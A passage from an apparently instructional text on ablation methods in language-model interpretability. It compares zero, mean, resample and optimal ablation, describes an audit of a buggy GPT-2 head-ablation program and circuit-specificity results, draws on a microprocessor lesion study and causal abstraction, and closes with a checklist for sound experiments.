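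Even if a head seems idle in all these tests, the result covers only the text and the combinations of parts that the researcher tried. The number of examples also matters. If removing the head changes none of 200 answers, the true share it would change could still be as high as 1.5%, at the 95% confidence level.

### How the replacement value changes the result

Part of the damage from zero ablation can come from the zero itself rather than from the missing information, because later layers may never have received a zero in training. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the loss of information "deletion" and the harm from a misleading replacement "spoofing". A misleading replacement can make the model treat one prompt as another, or conflict with information from the remaining parts.

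Unlike mean ablation, zero ablation removes a head's average output, which later layers may rely on. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, deliberately uses zero ablation, but treats a large drop in performance only as evidence that the model needs the heads in the sense that it does much worse with them completely switched off.

Li and Janson propose optimal ablation, which replaces a component's output with the constant that does the least harm:

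a* = the value of a that minimises the average over inputs x of L(M(x, a), M(x))

Here M(x) is the intact model's prediction, M(x, a) is its prediction with the component's output fixed at a, and L measures the difference between them. In practice, researchers start with a set to the component's average output and adjust it by gradient descent, leaving the model's weights unchanged. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that study models' internal workings, allows up to 1,000 adjustment steps and stops early if the loss on separate examples no longer improves.

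A simplified example shows how the methods differ. Suppose a component outputs 4 for singular subjects and 6 for plural ones, both equally common, and the loss is the squared difference from the correct output:

- Replacing the output with 0 gives a loss of 16 or 36, or 26 on average.
- Replacing it with the output for a random sentence gives a loss of 0 half the time and 4 the other half, or 2 on average.
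- Replacing it with the mean, 5, always gives a loss of 1.

None of the replacements contains any information about the sentence being tested, so the differences between the losses come entirely from spoofing. In this example, the mean is also the optimal constant. In a real network, later layers may never normally receive a value halfway between "singular" and "plural", and another constant may do less harm. Random replacement can't do better on average than the best constant, because its loss is an average over many constants.

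Li and Janson compared the methods on the Mary and John sentences, removing each head and feed-forward block of the smallest GPT-2 in turn. They also used counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names, so that little changes except the information the task requires.

| Method | Loss from optimal ablation as a share of the loss from this method (median component) | Agreement with the counterfactual ranking |
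|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For a typical component, zero ablation caused about nine times as much loss as optimal ablation, and mean ablation about three times as much. Agreement in the last column would be 1 if two methods ranked the components in the same order. Zero ablation therefore exaggerates the effects and also changes which components seem most important.

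The choice of ablation method can affect whether a circuit seems correct. To test a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and check whether the model still performs the task. When Li and Janson used mean, resample or counterfactual ablation, an automated search found circuits for the Mary and John task that were smaller than the one other researchers had traced by hand and had 84 to 85% less loss. With optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less loss, so the hand-traced circuit looked much better.

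The apparent location of an ability can also change with the type of damage. In one common test of how a model recalls facts, researchers disrupt the words "Eiffel Tower" and then restore a few layers at a time to see which bring back the answer "Paris". In GPT-2 XL, with random noise as the disruption, restoring the best group of five attention layers recovered 20.2% of the lost probability at the last word. With an optimal constant, layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6%. Groups centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered an average of 1.7% with the constant, compared with 7.0% with noise, so recall seemed to depend on far fewer layers.

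Because researchers fit the constant in optimal ablation to one task, it can supply anything that all the task's prompts have in common. Every answer in the Mary and John task is a name, so a head that always signals "a name comes next" might seem unimportant. Mean ablation has the same limitation if the average comes only from that task's prompts.

Sometimes the replacement value hardly matters. Zeroing the five mathematics heads that Bair and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B lowered the model's score on word problems by 40.6 points, and mean ablation lowered it by 36.3. In one Gemma model, Roll and colleagues found that replacing weights with the average of the whole matrix did almost the same damage as zeroing them, because that average was close to zero. But for the domain-specific neurons of Han and colleagues, most of the loss disappeared under mean ablation. Researchers can't tell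 in advance how much the replacement value will matter, so they need to try more than one.

### An audit of head ablation in GPT-2

Juli Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found that an existing head ablation program, which was supposed to remove one head at a time, did not remove any single head.

Each layer of the smallest GPT-2 has 12 heads, and each head produces 64 numbers for every token. The software joins these into a list of 768 numbers and multiplies the list by the output matrix, which gives another 768 numbers. The first 64 numbers in the original list come from the first head, while every number in the new list mixes the outputs of all 12 heads. The faulty program set 64 numbers to zero after the multiplication instead of before it.

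Suppose a layer has two heads that produce one number each, 2 and 3, and the output matrix converts these into their sum and difference, 5 and −1. Removing the first head should give 3 and −3. The faulty program would give 0 and −1, which doesn't correspond to removing either head.

Huang tested both versions on a copying task. The model read four common words, a full stop and the first three words again, and had to predict the fourth. The two versions' estimates of head importance had a correlation of only 0.057, and their top-five lists shared no heads. Two random lists of five from the model's 144 heads would usually share none either, so the faulty ranking was practically useless. The same thing happened with DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2. Huang found the error in one program and did not check how common it is, so it is unclear whether it affected any published results.

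#### Scores at the floor and ceiling

GPT-2 got 99.5% of the copying items right but none of the 200 sums, such as 7 + 12, in a second task. Its arithmetic accuracy was already zero, so the second task could not show damage from any head Huang removed.

Copying accuracy could fall, but it could also miss a lot of damage. The average log-probability of the correct word was −0.83, which corresponds to a probability of about 44%, and this could fall a long way without changing the model's answer. Huang therefore used log-probability to select and test the heads.

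#### A thousand control draws

Huang chose the five most important heads using half of the copying examples and measured their effects on the other half. Removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability by 0.412 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 44% to about 29%. Huang then drew 1,000 random sets of five heads. Their average effect was 0.029, and 90% of the sets fell between −0.033 and 0.113. Another 1,000 sets, drawn from the same layers as the chosen heads, averaged 0.051.

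None of the random sets had as large an effect as the chosen heads. If k of B random sets match or exceed the chosen one, the p-value is (k + 1)/(B + 1), which here is 1/1,001, or about 0.001. So the chosen heads clearly affect copying more than most heads do. However, each figure is an average of the effects of removing one head at a time. Huang never removed the five heads together, so the experiment can't show whether they duplicate or compensate for one another.

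The evidence that these heads are specific to copying was much weaker. Removing them lowered the log-probability by 0.139 more in copying than in arithmetic, so about two-thirds of the effect also appeared in arithmetic. Of the 1,000 random sets, 77 showed at least as large a difference, for a p-value of 0.078. In a larger run with 500 examples per task, which Huang had committed in advance to reporting, the difference shrank to 0.056 and the p-value rose to 0.274. In DistilGPT2, where the procedure selected different heads, the difference was 0.492, with a p-value of 0.001.

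The GPT-2 result doesn't establish that the heads are specific to copying, but it doesn't show that they are equally important for both tasks either. Arithmetic is a poor comparison because GPT-2 cannot do it, so a change in the log-probability of a correct sum may only reflect how much probability the model gives to numbers in general. A task that the model does about as well as copying would be a better test. Huang used only zero ablation, and four of the five heads were in the first two layers, whose output feeds almost the whole network. Removing them could therefore disrupt much more than copying.

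### Parts that every task needs

Removing a set of heads can easily do more damage than removing random heads, even if the set isn't specific to a task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tested this in five open models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, using six tasks that included addition, logic, the Mary and John sentences and school science. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they selected the 10% of heads and feed-forward blocks with the highest estimated importance. They defined the task's circuit as the components selected for at least half of the examples.

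Li and Subramani found that, on most tasks, ablating the task's circuit did more harm than ablating a random set with the same number of heads and blocks. But ablating another task's circuit did nearly as much harm as ablating the task's own. The difference was only 0.7 percentage points with one method of estimating importance and 5.4 with another. When they built circuits from individual feed-forward neurons, the differences were 29.4 and 26.8 points. They used zero ablation, and report that mean ablation led to the same conclusions.

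The low specificity is largely because the circuits overlap. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of which were whole feed-forward blocks. The selection method also mattered more than the task. On a scale from 0 (no shared components) to 1 (identical circuits), the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average, while the first method's circuits for different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

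Addition was an exception. The components found only in its circuit accounted for 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. This fits Bair and colleagues' evidence that a few heads are particularly important for arithmetic. Random controls of the right size could not have distinguished addition from the other tasks, because most circuits did better than random sets.

### Lesions in a microprocessor

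Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, raise a more general objection to learning how a system works by damaging it. They simulated the MOS 6502, a processor that engineers understand completely and that was used in early home computers. They disabled each of its 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether the processor could still start the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

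Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games, and disabling any one of the remaining 385 stopped one or two. Transistors carry out simple operations, such as part of adding two binary digits, and one game may depend on an operation that the others don't use. Disabling a transistor can therefore stop only Donkey Kong even if the transistor's function isn't specific to that game. The 1,565 transistors that could be disabled without effect aren't necessarily spare either, since another program might depend on them.

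Jonas and Kording argue that such a map gives almost no insight into how the processor works. An engineer would explain the processor in terms of registers that store numbers, a unit that does arithmetic and a cycle that reads and carries out instructions. They accept that being able to isolate one function, for instance by making the processor repeat the same calculation, would have made the lesions more informative.

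The comparison with a processor is partly unfair. A processor runs whatever program is in its memory, so its transistors could hardly be specific to one game. A language model has no separate program, and its abilities depend on its weights, so some parts could be specific to one ability. But models may be harder to study in another respect. Millière and Buckner point out that a single neuron often helps represent several concepts, so removing it can have effects throughout the network.

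He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) recommend that researchers state what kind of explanation they are offering. They use three levels proposed by the neuroscientist David Marr: what a system does, what procedure it follows and which physical parts carry out that procedure. A cash register adds prices, but it could do so in decimal or binary, and with gears or electronics. Breaking a part might show that the register needs that part to add, but not which procedure the register follows. Similarly, a drop in a language model's score after a head is removed might show that the model needs that head for the task, but not how the model does the task.

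### Testing a stated mechanism

The main reply to Jonas and Kording is that damage experiments can be much more informative if researchers first propose a mechanism and work out what it predicts. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) develops a mathematical theory of such tests. Researchers write down a simple algorithm and match each of its variables to part of the network. They then make the same change to a variable and its matching part, and check whether the algorithm and the network give the same result. The aim is to avoid "just-so" stories that have no connection to what happens inside the model.

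Suppose a model can add three numbers, and the hypothesis is that a certain group of heads carries the total of the first two. The experimenter can test this with activation patching, by inserting the group's output on 3 + 5 + 1 while the model works on 1 + 2 + 4. Different hypotheses predict different answers:

| What the group of heads carries | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| The total of the first two numbers | 8 + 4 = 12 |
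| The first number only | 3 + 2 + 4 = 9 |
| The second number only | 1 + 5 + 4 = 10 |
| Nothing relevant | 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 |

Zero ablation might cause errors under any of the first three hypotheses, so these errors would not show which one is right. This test is called an interchange intervention, and an answer of 12 supports the first hypothesis over the others. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes how researchers measure how well an algorithm fits a network by the share of swaps that give the predicted answer.

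A hypothesis can also predict that a swap will change nothing. If the heads carry only the sum of the first two numbers, replacing their output on 3 + 5 + 4 with their output on 2 + 6 + 1 should leave the answer at 12, because 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 both equal 8. If the answer changes, the hypothesis is incomplete. Causal scrubbing uses swaps of this kind to test explanations of a model's behaviour.

This theory also covers ablation, which Geiger and colleagues treat as a test of a very small causal model with three variables, two of which affect the third. Testing only whether damage lowers a score is therefore legitimate but weak, because many mechanisms could cause the same drop. It is a stronger test to predict that one ability will suffer and another won't, and stronger still to predict a particular wrong answer.

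Geiger and colleagues also emphasise that researchers can measure and change every number in a network exactly, so they can test claims about its structure very strictly. Jonas and Kording had the same access to their simulated processor, but it did not help them much. Causal abstraction differs from their approach mainly in that it starts from a specific hypothesis about the mechanism. Researchers have to find that hypothesis themselves, and single removals may still help them decide where to look.

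According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), Sutter and colleagues showed that researchers can match any algorithm to any network if the rule they use to match the algorithm's variables to the network's activity is flexible enough. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) raises the same concern about non-linear matching. A match is therefore much stronger evidence when the rule is simple, such as one that assigns each variable to a fixed set of heads.

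A swapped value can also create a combination of activations that the network never produces on ordinary text. The model might then give the predicted answer through a pathway it doesn't normally use. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* notes a demonstrated case in which an intervention worked through a normally dormant pathway, although other researchers dispute how often this happens.

Researchers can test how reliable damage experiments are by running them on a network whose mechanism they already know. For example, they can translate a program directly into a transformer's weights, then check an experimenter's conclusions against the program. Jonas and Kording similarly recommended that neuroscientists first try their methods on machines that people understand. Success on such a network wouldn't guarantee success on a trained language model, but failure would be a good reason to distrust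 the method.

### Checks for a sound experiment

The necessary checks can be cheap, at least for small models. Huang's full analysis of GPT-2 took less than four minutes on a computer without a graphics processor. The control draws needed no further runs of the model because they reused the effects of removing single heads. A sound experiment needs the following:

1. **A prediction.** State the proposed role of the part before running the test, and say which result would count against it.
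2. **Tested code.** Confirm that the program changes only the intended part, and that the model's original output returns when the program is switched off.
3. **A suitable task and score.** Choose a task that the model can do but sometimes fails, and record log-probabilities as well as accuracy.
4. **More than one replacement value.** Compare zero ablation with at least one method that uses typical or optimal values.
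5. **Separate examples.** Select the parts on one set of examples and measure the damage on another.
6. **Matched controls.** Remove many random sets with the same number and types of parts, from the same layers. Five random sets can't give a p-value below 0.17, and reaching 0.05 takes at least 19.
7. **A comparison task.** Use another task of similar difficulty to test whether the damage is specific. A claim that two abilities depend on separate parts also needs a double dissociation.
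8. **Joint removals.** Before calling a part redundant, remove it together with its likely substitutes. Also remove a part that the task is known to need, to make sure the test can detect damage at all.
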